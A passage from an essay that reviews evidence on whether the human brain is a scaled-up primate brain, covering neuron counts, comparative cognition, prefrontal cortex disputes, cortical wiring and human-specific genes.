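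| Species | Brain mass (grams) | Cortical neurons predicted (billions) | Cortical neurons counted (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Baboon | 152 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Orangutan | 422 | 7.7 | none given |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 8.2 | 6–7 |
| Gorilla | 574 | 10.3 | none given |
| Human | 1,460 | 24.5 | 16.3 |

It is safer to treat the chimpanzee total as an estimate. It appears among the counts, but the paper that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite for it covers only the primary visual cortex, judging by its title. On these numbers, a human has about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee. The lowest human average would give a ratio of one and a half, and the highest a little over three.

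### What "scaled-up" leaves out

Herculano-Houzel concluded that the human brain is a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". "Linearly" means that brain mass increases nearly in proportion to the number of neurons, as it does in other primates. *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012) extended the claim to energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which is about as much as expected for that many primate neurons.

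Herculano-Houzel wrote that the phrase does not diminish the role that changes in particular areas of the cortex, or in the fibres beneath them, may play in human thought. Her counts covered only large divisions of the brain, such as the whole cortex.

Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, showed that white matter, the long fibres that connect distant regions, increases faster than brain volume in monkeys and apes. It makes up 9% of the brain in the pygmy marmoset and about 35% in humans. Humans lie on the same curve as the other species, so their larger share of white matter needs no explanation beyond brain size.

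Individual neurons may have changed too. *Of mice and men* compared the branches of human and mouse neurons from the same layers of cortex and found that enlarging a mouse neuron would not produce a human one. But the mouse and human lineages split so long ago that the difference could have arisen well before apes existed. Testing the short-time argument requires the same comparison between humans and chimpanzees.

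### Brain size relative to the body

Before anyone could count neurons, researchers needed a measure that put humans ahead of elephants and whales, whose brains are larger. They usually used the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is an animal's actual brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body mass. The expected value comes from a curve fit to brain and body mass across many species. Humans have an EQ of about seven when compared with mammals in general and about three when compared with other primates.

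The encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body, ranks capuchin monkeys well above gorillas, although gorillas do better on tests of cognition. The measure was based on the idea that a large body needs a large brain to run it, and that only what is left over can serve intelligence. But a small animal's brain can be far larger than expected for its body and still have few neurons left over.

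EQ also falls when a species grows heavier and its brain stays the same size, though the animal may be as capable as before. This may have happened in gorillas. *Why big brains?* reports that in carnivores brain size lags behind body size over evolutionary time, so a high or low EQ may result from a recent change in body size.

### Does size predict performance?

If larger brains bring more ability, larger-brained species should do better on the same tests. In 2007 Deaner and colleagues compared several brain measures with a meta-analysis of cognitive tests on non-human primates. Absolute brain size predicted performance best, ahead of EQ. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* calls this result counterintuitive and argues that neither measure is enough alone, since two species with brains of the same size but different body sizes may have different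 amounts of brain left over after meeting the body's needs.

MacLean and colleagues (2014) ran the largest direct test, with 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes the test's two tasks. In one, an animal repeatedly found food in the same place, then watched an experimenter move it and had to search in the new place. In the other, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent tube, and the animal still had to go round to the end, although it could see the food straight ahead. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success and explained considerably more of the variation than brain volume adjusted for body mass.

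*Self-control has a social role in primates* points out that, within the overall result, the correlation with brain size was significant in monkeys and apes (p < 0.01) but not in other mammals (p = 0.71). These p-values measure how easily chance could produce the pattern, not how strong it is, but they don't support a rule that covers all mammals. In other tests, a different measure, relative brain size, predicted which of 39 carnivore species solved a problem, according to *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review that calls the whole hypothesis "highly controversial".

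Even within primates, these are correlations. *Whatever you want* reports that body size alone accounts for over 90% of the differences in brain size between primate species, and larger-brained species tend to live longer and mature later. Any of these traits could contribute to success on a test. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* notes that virtually all the evidence in this field is correlational.

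Breeding experiments come closer to testing whether more neurons cause better performance. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which researchers bred guppies for larger or smaller brains, and the guppies with more neurons performed better. Studies of laboratory mice found no such effect.

These tasks also demand much less than System 2 reasoning. To walk round a transparent tube, an animal has to hold back one movement, not work through a series of steps. The samples stop at the great apes, so applying the trend to humans means extending it to a brain three times as large as any ape's. Herculano-Houzel suggested that the benefit of extra neurons might grow much faster than their number, because they work in combination, and might even jump at some threshold. If so, tripling an ape's brain would matter more than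 tripling a small monkey's. She offered no measurements for this, and a trend among apes and monkeys could not reveal a threshold that only humans had crossed.

### Elephants and whales

An African elephant has many more neurons than a person. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues report 5.6 billion neurons in its cortex and 45 in its cerebellum for each one in the cortex, compared with about four in most mammals. Its cerebellum alone therefore has roughly 250 billion neurons, nearly three times as many as a whole human brain.

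In 2009 Herculano-Houzel speculated that elephants and whales might have far fewer neurons than humans, and the scaling rule for rodent brains predicted only 23 billion for an elephant. Her guess was wrong for the elephant's whole brain but right for its cortex, which has about a third as many neurons as the human cortex. Her group has since treated the cortical count as what matters for cognition, and has suggested that the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons serve sensation and movement, perhaps of the trunk. There are independent reasons to connect the cortex with reasoning, but the cortical count fits partly because it was chosen after the whole-brain count failed.

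Whales also seemed to be a problem for the idea that reasoning ability depends on the number of cortical neurons. Stereological studies reported about 13 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale, 15 billion in the harbour porpoise and over 37 billion in the pilot whale, more than twice the human number. If the pilot whale figure were right, either pilot whales would reason better than people or the number of cortical neurons would be a poor guide to reasoning.

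Whales are close relatives of cattle, hippopotamuses and other even-toed hoofed mammals. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (2014) reported the group's neuron counts for that order, which has a highly folded cortex with few neurons. Based on these scaling rules, the group predicted about 3 billion cortical neurons for the pilot whale. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested the approach on a minke whale. They cut the cortex of one hemisphere into 148 blocks, counted the neurons in each block and doubled the total. The result was 3.2 billion neurons, which is close to the 3.4 billion predicted for a non-primate cortex of that mass and a quarter of the stereological estimate.

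They blame the earlier result on thin sampling. The stereologists had used 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably fewer than one per frame. The two methods roughly agree on the whale's glia, the supporting cells, which are far more common and so easier to sample. However, thin sampling should make estimates erratic, so it does not fully explain why the figures for three species all came out high. An older count in the fin whale was also high, at 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram of cortex, against about 2,400 in the minke's grey matter. But even 7,000 per milligram would give the minke only 8 billion cortical neurons, half the human number.

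The new count comes from a single animal. Nobody has yet used the method on a pilot whale or an orca, for which the rules predict 3.0 and 4.7 billion neurons. Caspar and colleagues, who doubt that neuron counts indicate much about intelligence, had cited whales as animals with more cortical neurons than humans but no greater ability. They withdrew that argument in December 2025 in response to the new count.

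### Crows and parrots

Birds pose the opposite problem, because some perform very well with very small brains. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds matched great apes on the transparent-tube task. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, noted that larger-brained birds did better than smaller-brained ones, so absolute brain size seemed to matter among birds, even though it did not predict how they would compare with primates.

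Neuron counts explain much of the puzzle that brain mass creates, because some small brains pack their neurons densely. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues rank macaws alongside baboons, elephants and the minke whale in the number of neurons in the cortex or its counterpart in birds, though a macaw is small enough to perch on a person's arm and the whale's brain weighs 2.7 kilograms. Part of the puzzle remains, because the same ranking puts macaws below the great apes.

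The tube task may be too easy to separate the best performers. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports good results from a small songbird, a species few people would rank with chimpanzees. In MacLean's other task, in which the food was moved, birds did no better than chance, although the sample included only three bird species. Because birds match apes on one test and perform at chance on the other, the results are not yet much use for testing whether neuron counts predict self-control.

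Better evidence comes from behaviour in the wild. According to Caspar and colleagues, only one study so far, by Sol and colleagues, has combined real neuron counts with statistics that allow for shared ancestry. Sol and colleagues found that birds with more neurons more often invent new ways of feeding. But the number of neurons relative to body size also predicted innovation, so the study doesn't show which measure is the better predictor. Caspar and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons is one of many influences on cognition and too noisy a measure to predict what a given species can do.

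### Is human brain size exceptional?

Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues also argued that the human brain is an ordinary size for the human body. In their comparison with other primates, it was only 10% heavier than expected. They suggested that the great apes were the exception, with bodies unusually large for their brains.

Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, rejected the 10% figure for two reasons. The calculation treated species as independent, although close relatives resemble each other because they share ancestors. It also included humans when fitting the line, and a species at the far end of the data pulls the line towards itself. Their analysis left out humans and all our extinct relatives since the split, and used the family tree of more than 200 other primates. It predicted a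 brain volume of 438 millilitres for a primate of human body mass, whereas the human volume was 1,478 millilitres, or 238% more.

That human figure comes from fossil skulls, which were larger than today's average. With the paper's modern average of 1,268 millilitres, the excess would be about 190%, which is still very large. Caspar and colleagues, by contrast, find that humans have about as many neurons as their body mass predicts. Their graph uses logarithmic scales and covers animals of very different sizes, so a threefold difference from the prediction can look small.

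The human brain's exceptional size supports the scaling view more than it weakens it. That view requires the brain to have grown a great deal since the last common ancestor, and Miller and colleagues show that it did, far more than a heavier body would explain. Their finding is consistent with the neuron counts, which measure how many neurons a brain of a given mass contains, not how large a brain a given body should have. But it undermines the claim that nothing unusual happened to human brains. Selection must have favoured larger brains, or something that came with them, and could have favoured other changes at the same time.

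The human brain may have become larger with little new design. Herculano-Houzel cites the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's observation that the human brain keeps growing as though it were in a larger body. Selection can readily prolong an organ's growth, so a few million years would be ample time for this change to evolve.

Miller and colleagues also checked whether one part of the brain had outgrown the others. Human neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex, is about as large as expected from the size of the rest of the brain. The cerebellum did grow relative to the rest, but in the common ancestors of all apes, long before the human lineage began. These findings suggest that the human brain expanded largely as a whole. However, the volumes of entire structures would not show whether more of the neocortex had become devoted to planning and less to vision or movement.

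## Brain regions and wiring

A neocortex of the expected overall size could still contain a different mix of parts from an ape's. The short-time argument depends on none of those parts being a new organ of thought. The obvious place to look for one is the prefrontal cortex, which lies in front of the areas that control movement. Much of what System 2 does is overrule automatic responses, and Levy (2023), in *The prefrontal cortex*, described patients with severe damage there who could not help reacting to whatever was in front of them. When an examiner placed his hands in a patient's hands, the patient grasped them, even after the examiner had said not to. The patients said they knew they should not do it but could not stop themselves.

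Rhesus monkeys also have a prefrontal cortex and, like humans, use it for working memory and for holding back responses. The region as a whole is therefore much older than the human lineage. Neuroscientists disagree about whether it takes up an unusually large share of the human brain, and whether any areas within it are new.

### The dispute over the prefrontal share

Levy cites Korbinian Brodmann, who mapped the cortex by its cell layers in the early twentieth century and estimated that the prefrontal region makes up 29% of the cortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. Katerina Semendeferi and her colleagues challenged this view in 2002. They scanned 10 humans, 15 great apes, four lesser apes and five monkeys and found that humans have no more frontal cortex than expected for a primate with a brain our size, according to Scientific American's *Brain Study Casts Doubt on Theory of How Human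 Intelligence Evolved*. In *Humans and great apes share a large frontal cortex*, they suggested that differences in individual areas and richer connections might explain human abilities instead. However, they measured the whole frontal lobe, which includes areas that control movement, rather than the prefrontal region alone.

Barton and Venditti (2013), in *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large*, reached a similar conclusion from five data sets. They accepted that the frontal region takes up a larger proportion of the human brain, but pointed out that parts of a brain normally grow at different rates as it gets bigger. Once they allowed for this, human frontal regions were as large as expected from the size of the other structures. Relative frontal size had also changed faster on some other branches of the primate tree than on the human one.

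Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, counted cells instead of measuring volume. They found that the prefrontal region holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. Herculano-Houzel, who directed the work, said in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* that people should "drop the idea that the human brain is exceptional". The seven other species were monkeys and a galago, a small relative of the lemurs. The sample included no other apes, so the results don't establish whether the share changed after the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

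Other teams have found an enlarged prefrontal share. Schoenemann, Sheehan and Glotzer (2005), in *Prefrontal white matter volume is disproportionately larger in humans*, scanned 46 brains from 11 species and found that humans differed most from the other species in the white matter beneath the prefrontal cortex. Smaers, Gómez-Robles and colleagues (2017), in *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans*, found that the prefrontal cortex of both great apes and humans is larger than the trend in other primates predicts. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, scanned 60 humans, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaques, and found that the prefrontal share was up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees and up to 1.9 times as large as in macaques.

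### Where the region ends

Much of the disagreement comes from where researchers draw the region's rear boundary. Many anatomists define the region by a layer of small, densely packed neurons that fades out towards the motor areas. As Levy explains, this rule leaves out some areas on the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobe. A rule based on fibres from one part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, includes too much, because that part also sends fibres to other lobes.

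Gabi's and Schoenemann's teams used a simpler rule. They counted all the cortex in front of the forward bend of the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The bend is easy to find, but in humans more of the prefrontal cortex lies behind it. Donahue and colleagues compared this landmark with two boundaries based on cell layers and other evidence:

| Measure | Human | Chimpanzee | Macaque |
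|---|---|---|---|
| Share of grey matter in front of the bend | 15% | 14% | 10% |
| Share of grey matter, narrow boundary based on cell layers | 21% | 17% | 13% |
| Share of grey matter, wider boundary that adds areas involved in thought | 26% | not measured | 14% |
| Share of white matter in front of the bend | 12% | 7% | 5% |

Under the landmark rule, humans and chimpanzees barely differ in grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the cortex's neurons. The landmark leaves out about a quarter of the narrowly defined region in humans and a fifth in chimpanzees, so it understates the difference. The chimpanzee boundary is uncertain, because Donahue's team had to transfer it from an old atlas of cell layers and had no brain-activity studies to check it against.

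Neuron counts depend just as much on where the boundary is drawn. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports a study that put 34% of human cortical neurons in the frontal lobe and 85% of those in the prefrontal cortex, which included areas that prepare movements. That makes 29% of the total, compared with Gabi's 8%. Results can differ even when studies use the same landmark. Gabi's team, which had one hemisphere per species, found 10% of human grey matter in front of the bend, while Donahue's found 15%.

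### What to compare it with

Donahue's figures also show that the relative enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex depends on the region used for comparison. The human prefrontal cortex, narrowly defined, has 4.5 times as much grey matter as the chimpanzee's. The ratio is 3.8 for the whole cortex and 1.9 for the primary visual cortex, which receives signals from the eyes. The prefrontal ratio is therefore 1.2 times the whole-cortex ratio and 2.4 times the visual-cortex ratio.

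Smaers and colleagues prefer to compare the prefrontal cortex with visual and motor areas, because it works on information that the sensory areas have already processed. Donahue and colleagues note that the rest of the cortex includes other association areas, which combine information from several sources and have also expanded, so using it as the baseline makes prefrontal growth look smaller. But the ratio of prefrontal to visual cortex may be high partly because the visual area grew slowly. Chimpanzees already see well, and a larger brain need not have better eyesight.

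When Smaers and colleagues did use the rest of the cortex as the baseline, the evidence was weaker. In their own data, the human excess in grey matter was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061), but the excess in white matter was (p = 0.027). Brodmann's data gave a clearer result (p = 0.007), but they cover only nine species, and the only great apes among them are humans and chimpanzees.

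Barton and Montgomery, in *Proportional versus relative size as metrics in human brain evolution*, replied to Donahue's team that nobody disputed the larger prefrontal proportion of the human brain, only whether it was meaningful. A larger brain may need disproportionately more prefrontal white matter just to keep distant regions connected and signals arriving on time, so a larger share does not necessarily give the region more influence.

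A rough calculation from Donahue's volumes partly supports them. If the trend from macaque to chimpanzee had continued up to a cortex of human size, humans would have about 120 cubic centimetres of prefrontal grey matter, more than the 105 they have. The same method predicts about 41 cubic centimetres of white matter in front of the bend, less than the 52 that the team measured. Extrapolating from two species to a third is unreliable, but the result suggests that any unusual growth was in the connections.

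The comparison with chimpanzees matters most for the short-time argument. If humans had kept the chimpanzee's 17% share, they would have about 89 cubic centimetres of prefrontal grey matter. Roughly four-fifths of the increase over the chimpanzee's 23 cubic centimetres therefore comes from a larger cortex, and one-fifth from a larger share. Some of the larger share may also be a normal effect of size. Smaers and colleagues trace the main departure from the monkey trend to the ancestors of all great apes, 15 to 19 million years ago. They also found that the prefrontal cortex later increased relative to other association areas in the human lineage.

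### Old areas and possible new ones

An ordinary share could still contain new areas. *Developmental dynamics of the prefrontal cortical SST and PV interneuron networks* reports 26 distinct prefrontal areas in marmosets, 35 in macaques and 45 in humans. These numbers partly depend on how finely each anatomist divided the cortex, and without a count for chimpanzees they cannot show that any area appeared after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Brodmann found no counterpart in other primates for three human frontal areas, which he numbered 45, 46 and 47, but later anatomists used all three numbers on maps of the rhesus monkey's brain.

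*Homology of neocortical areas in rats and primates* reports that macaques and humans have equivalent types of cortex, judged by their layers, and that the types with more elaborate layers cover a larger share of the human brain. The evidence so far suggests that old areas enlarged unevenly. *Genetic mapping and evolutionary analysis of human-expanded cognitive networks*, which matched the cortical surfaces of 29 chimpanzees and 30 humans, found fourfold expansion in part of the lower frontal lobe but only 1.3-fold expansion in the strip that controls movement. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites a sixfold difference in Broca's area, a frontal area important for speech.

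*Evolutionary Specializations of the Human Prefrontal Cortex* reconciles much of the evidence. The lobes have similar proportions in humans and great apes, but association cortex takes up more of each lobe in humans, especially in the prefrontal cortex. Selection could probably produce this shift within a few million years. The shift would make "a larger ape brain" an incomplete description of the human brain, though it would not add an organ.

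### How growth could change the wiring

Randy Buckner and Fenna Krienen proposed that a larger cortex could reorganise with little new genetic instruction. They call this the tethering hypothesis and set it out in *The evolution of distributed association networks in the human brain* (2013).

Early in development, chemical signals spread across the cortex in gradients, and nerve fibres bring activity from the senses. Both help to organise nearby tissue into chains of areas. In vision, for example, one area responds to edges and sends its output to another that responds to shapes. In a small brain, most of the cortex lies close to where the chemical signals originate or the fibres arrive. If the cortex expands but these influences do not reach much further, they do little to organise the large region in between.

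Buckner and Krienen suggested that neurons in this territory connect with each other instead. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's Randy Buckner and Fenna Krienen say areas of the brain were*, Buckner proposed that "as things get bigger, these in-between regions start wiring to each other". This would produce networks that link distant parts of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes and mature late. These networks may have made language and planning possible, though Buckner did not think they evolved specifically for either.

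If the hypothesis is right, growth alone can produce new circuits, so scaling and a new circuit plan are compatible explanations. Differences between human and ape wiring would then not refute the short-time argument. It would also be less plausible that a larger brain simply does more of what a smaller one did.

The association areas did expand most, as the hypothesis requires. *The Brain's Topographical Organization Shapes Dynamic Interaction Patterns That Support Flexible Behavior* compared two parts of a network involved in deliberate control. The part further from the sensory and motor areas had expanded more between macaques and humans (p = 0.039), and its pattern of connections was less similar between the two species (p = 0.002). But these results show only that expansion and reorganisation occur together, which would also happen if a genetic change had caused both.

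Macaques provide a harder test of the hypothesis. *Gradients of connectivity distance in the cerebral cortex of the macaque monkey* found that areas further from the primary sensory and motor cortex have stronger connections with distant regions, much as in humans. This fits the idea that distance affects wiring, but it also means long-range networks did not first appear when the human brain tripled in size. The hypothesis would be doubtful if small-brained primates had the same networks in the same proportions, or if enlarging the cortex in an experiment merely extended the sensory chains. It would also fail if association cortex needed its own genetic instructions to form.

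*Competing programs shape cortical sensorimotor–association axis* (Tsyporin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) challenges the tethering hypothesis on how association cortex gets its space. In this account, two patterns of gene activity compete for territory, one typical of sensory and motor areas and the other of association areas. The Transmitter's *Cortical territories compete in developmental space race* contrasts this with tethering, in which association cortex fills the space left over.

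*Two gradients, one cortex* (Paxinos and Kassem, 2026) describes the experiment behind the new model. When researchers deleted either of two genes, the fibres that normally run between the thalamus and the cortex failed to form. A marker of sensory areas disappeared from the cortex, and a marker of association areas spread. The cortex therefore seems to develop into association cortex without sensory input, which is close to what Buckner and Krienen supposed. But in the new model, the amount of association cortex depends on timing. The thalamic neurons that carry sensory signals form later in primates than in rodents, which gives association areas more time to develop.

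Paxinos and Kassem doubt that timing is the whole explanation, because hedgehogs have large, sharply bounded sensory areas even though the fibres reaching these areas from the thalamus are diffuse. Either way, the known difference in timing is between primates and rodents, so the change is far older than the human lineage. A further delay in humans compared with chimpanzees would be better evidence of a recent change in development, and it might need only a small genetic change.

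### Language tracts

The clearest candidate for new human wiring is the arcuate fasciculus, a curved bundle of fibres that links language areas in the frontal and temporal lobes. *Comparative Analysis of the Macroscale Structural Connectivity* finds that several prefrontal regions have largely similar connections in macaques and humans, but cites pronounced differences in the arcuate and one other long tract. The human and macaque lineages separated some 25 million years ago, so these changes could have come well before the human–chimpanzee split.

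In 2008, James Rilling and colleagues compared the arcuate fasciculus in humans, chimpanzees and macaques, using scans that infer the direction of nerve fibres from the movement of water. In humans, the tract had a large branch into the middle and lower temporal lobe, where people store much of what they know about word meanings. This branch was much smaller in chimpanzees, and smaller still or absent in macaques. Such scans cannot follow single fibres and sometimes show false connections, but a difference this large is probably real.

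The tract is therefore an enlarged or extended version of one that apes have. This is evidence against a new organ, but the change could still have been important. If System 2 works as a loop through System 1 and working memory, a stronger link between word meanings and the brain's speech systems could help people reason in inner speech. Some of the difference between humans and apes may also come from use. Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues reported in 2014 that part of the left arcuate differed between adults who could read and adults who had never learned, so adult scans show the effects of experience as well as inheritance.

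### The cerebellum

The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, and scientists long thought it mainly aided movement. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* (Magielse, Heuer and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that it also contributes to verbal working memory and decision-making. Its outer parts, particularly the regions called crura I and II, exchange signals with the prefrontal cortex and other association areas, and seem to have expanded substantially in great apes and humans.

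The expansion of the cerebellum looks more like scaling than a new design. The cerebellum's internal circuit is almost identical across vertebrates, so what each part does depends heavily on where it receives signals from and where it sends them. Capuchin monkeys already have separate loops for movement and for other functions. Great apes share the expansion with humans, so much of it probably happened before the human lineage split from those of other great apes.

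The cerebellum may nevertheless have helped human reasoning more than the disputes over the prefrontal cortex suggest. Magielse and colleagues discuss one theory that it helps make practised behaviour, including practised thought, automatic, which frees working memory for other things. This could let someone who knows the multiplication tables concentrate on the steps of a long calculation.

### Is cortex general-purpose tissue?

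Alexander and the commenter both argued that most of the cortex is the same kind of tissue and learns different tasks because it receives different inputs. The most direct evidence comes from experiments on newborn ferrets. Starting in the 1980s, Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected fibres from the ferrets' eyes to the part of the thalamus that normally passes sound signals to the auditory cortex. Many neurons in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. When researchers later presented lights that only the rewired pathway could detect, the ferrets responded to them as lights, not sounds.

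People who become blind early in life use their visual cortex to read Braille. When Cohen and colleagues disrupted it with magnetic pulses in 1997, these readers made more mistakes. In 2011 Bedny and colleagues found that parts of the visual cortex in people blind from birth responded to spoken sentences much as language areas do. If tissue that normally handles sight can take part in language, perhaps language did not need specialised tissue.

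The reading area suggests how connections steer this process. Saygin and colleagues scanned children at age five, before most of them could read, and again at eight. A patch of cortex's connections at five predicted whether it would respond to words at eight. Alexander was therefore right that a patch's connections matter, but those connections were in place before the children learned to read, so not just any useful patch of cortex could have become the reading area.

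These cases also don't show that cortex is fully interchangeable. The rewired ferrets' auditory cortex formed a less orderly map of angles than normal visual cortex does. In 2023 Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed classic studies of this kind and argued that in most of them, a region's existing weak abilities grew stronger when it lost its main input. In Levy's patients, the rest of the cortex did not take over deliberate control after the damage, at least in adulthood.

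The tissue also differs from place to place. The layer of small neurons that helps define the prefrontal cortex is thick in the primary visual cortex and hard to find in the motor cortex. Huang and colleagues, whose work Paxinos and Kassem review, found two opposing patterns of gene activity across the marmoset cortex, one strongest in the primary sensory areas and the other in the oldest parts of the cortex. They found the same patterns in mice, macaques and humans, so the basic arrangement is at least 90 million years old. Some details may be more recent. *Human visual cortex is organized along two genetically opposed hierarchical gradients* reports that only some of the genes whose activity rises or falls steadily across the human visual cortex also do so in macaques, though the macaque data covered fewer places.

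The cortex is flexible but not uniform, so old tissue could plausibly have taken on new kinds of reasoning as it expanded and received new inputs. This weakens the case for a dedicated reasoning organ.

Even a perfectly uniform cortex, however, would not rule out a new learning rule. Uniformity means that the regions of one brain resemble each other, while the short-time argument is about whether human brains work the same way as ape brains. A mutation that changed how connections strengthen throughout the cortex would affect every region. Human visual, auditory and prefrontal tissue would still look alike, and an experimenter who swapped their inputs would get the same results as before. The change would not show in the size of the regions or the course of the main tracts, so researchers have to look for it in the genes and cells of humans and chimpanzees.

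## Genes and cells that changed after the split

Humans and chimpanzees differ at more than 35 million single letters of DNA, according to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (Lancaster, 2024). Most of these differences probably do nothing, and biologists have linked very few to an effect on the brain.

### How different the genomes are

The familiar figure of 99% similarity between humans and chimpanzees comes from comparing single letters in the stretches of DNA that line up between the two genomes. The genomes differ at 35 million of about 3 billion letters, or 1.2%. Insertions, deletions and rearrangements affect more than 90 million other letters, which brings the total difference to about 4%, compared with more than 20% between mice and rats.

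Even the 4% figure leaves out much of the repetitive DNA that older methods could not piece together. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) published almost gap-free genomes for six ape species. They found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome had no simple one-to-one match in another. That range covers all the apes, not just humans and chimpanzees, and some of the unmatched DNA reflects the difficulty of aligning repeats. The unmatched stretches affected 5 to 15 times as much DNA as single-letter changes. "99% the same" and "less than 90% the same" can therefore both be correct, depending on whether you count changed letters or all the DNA without a clear match.

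Human and chimpanzee proteins are nearly identical, and in the 1970s the geneticist Mary-Claire King proposed that the important differences lie in the DNA that controls when and where genes are active. Later work on other vertebrates supports this. In their 2026 review, *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain*, Song, Greenberg and colleagues cite evidence that more than 80% of useful changes are in this regulatory DNA. They also think that most differences between humans and other species, in both DNA and gene activity, spread by chance and have little or no effect.

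Estimates from the complete genomes place the split at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, the recent end of the usual range. If that is right, the changes that mattered happened in slightly less time than usually assumed.

### Genes that add neurons

The cortex grows from progenitors, cells that first multiply and later produce neurons. Some genes found only in humans keep progenitors multiplying. These genes began as accidental copies of older ones. A copy can change freely while the original keeps working, but few copies become working genes. Of about 100 duplicated genes in humans, Song and colleagues count about 10 that are active, present in every genome examined and free of common faults.

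Researchers have added ARHGAP11B, one of the best-known gene copies, to animals that lack it. In developing mice, it increased the number of progenitors and made parts of the normally smooth cortex fold. In marmosets, which are small monkeys, it made the brain slightly larger and added a fold. It also seems to increase the number of progenitors in chimpanzee organoids, which are small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells.

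These experiments do not establish how much ARHGAP11B contributed to human evolution. As Lancaster points out, they used many artificially inserted copies, which is not how the gene evolved. In marmosets, the extra neurons were all in the upper layers of the cortex, which are not enlarged in humans compared with other apes. Some healthy people have no working copy of ARHGAP11B.

The evidence is better for a group of genes called NOTCH2NL. Humans have three that work, while other apes have a single version that does not. The human genes strengthen Notch, an ancient signal that keeps progenitors dividing. Adding NOTCH2NL increased the number of progenitors in mouse cortex and in human cell cultures, and when researchers removed two of the genes from human organoids, cells turned into neurons too early. Everyone in a database of 76,215 healthy people has at least one working copy of NOTCH2NLA,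 one of the three genes. Among people missing the part of chromosome 1 that contains these genes, 72% have an unusually small head, and among those with an extra copy of that part, 42% have an unusually large one. But it also contains other genes, so NOTCH2NL may not be the only cause.

### Switches that changed fast

Human accelerated regions (HARs) are stretches of DNA that hardly changed in other mammals but changed quickly in the human lineage. One, HAR1, has 18 changed letters where the usual rate would have produced 0.27, according to *Synthesis, purification and crystallization of a putative critical bulge of HAR1 RNA*. Nearly all HARs lie outside the DNA that codes for proteins. Many are enhancers, switches that raise a gene's activity at particular times and places.

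Most HARs changed less dramatically than HAR1. *The role of contactin-associated protein-like 2 in neurodevelopmental disease and human cerebral* reports that they average 266 letters, with about 1.7 human changes per 100. The 3,171 known HARs therefore contain roughly 14,000 changes. That is about 0.04% of the 35 million letter differences between humans and chimpanzees, contrary to Gadye's claim in *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* that HARs make up a big portion of the 1% difference.

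Rapid change in a stretch of DNA does not prove that the changes were useful. All 18 changes in HAR1 replaced an A or T with a C or G, and a bias in DNA repair can produce this pattern even when the changes bring no benefit. Whalen, Inoue and colleagues found in *Machine learning dissection of human accelerated regions in primate neurodevelopment* that 43% of HARs contain changes with large effects in opposite directions, so some changes may have offset others. When researchers deleted HARs from neural stem cells, only 15 of the 409 deletions they tested affected how the cells multiplied.

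Chimpanzees also have many fast-changing regions of DNA. In *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved*, Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2025) looked for the fastest-changing regions in several apes, whether or not those regions had stayed the same in other mammals. Using the same standard for each species, they found 1,596 regions in humans, 2,517 in chimpanzees and 2,403 in bonobos.

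The best-studied human accelerated region is HARE5, which controls a gene called FZD8 that helps progenitors respond to a growth signal. Boyd, Skove and colleagues (2015) put human or chimpanzee HARE5 into mice, attached to an extra copy of the gene. The human version acted earlier and more strongly. Mice with it had brains 12% larger than those of mice with the chimpanzee version, according to Rood in *Bigger Brains*. But *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* notes that the experiment did not control for where the inserted DNA landed in the genome, which can alter its activity.

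Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025), in *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, used a more precise method, editing the human sequence into the mouse genome. The mice had a larger neocortex with more excitatory neurons, and activity in different cortical regions became more independent. ZME Science put the size increase at about 6%. The team also swapped the human and chimpanzee versions, which differ by four DNA letters, in stem cells from both species. Human progenitors with the chimpanzee letters multiplied less, and chimpanzee progenitors with the human letters multiplied more. In SciTechDaily's *4 Tiny DNA Tweaks That Supercharged the Human Brain* (2025), Debra Silver, who led the work, calls the effects "subtle".

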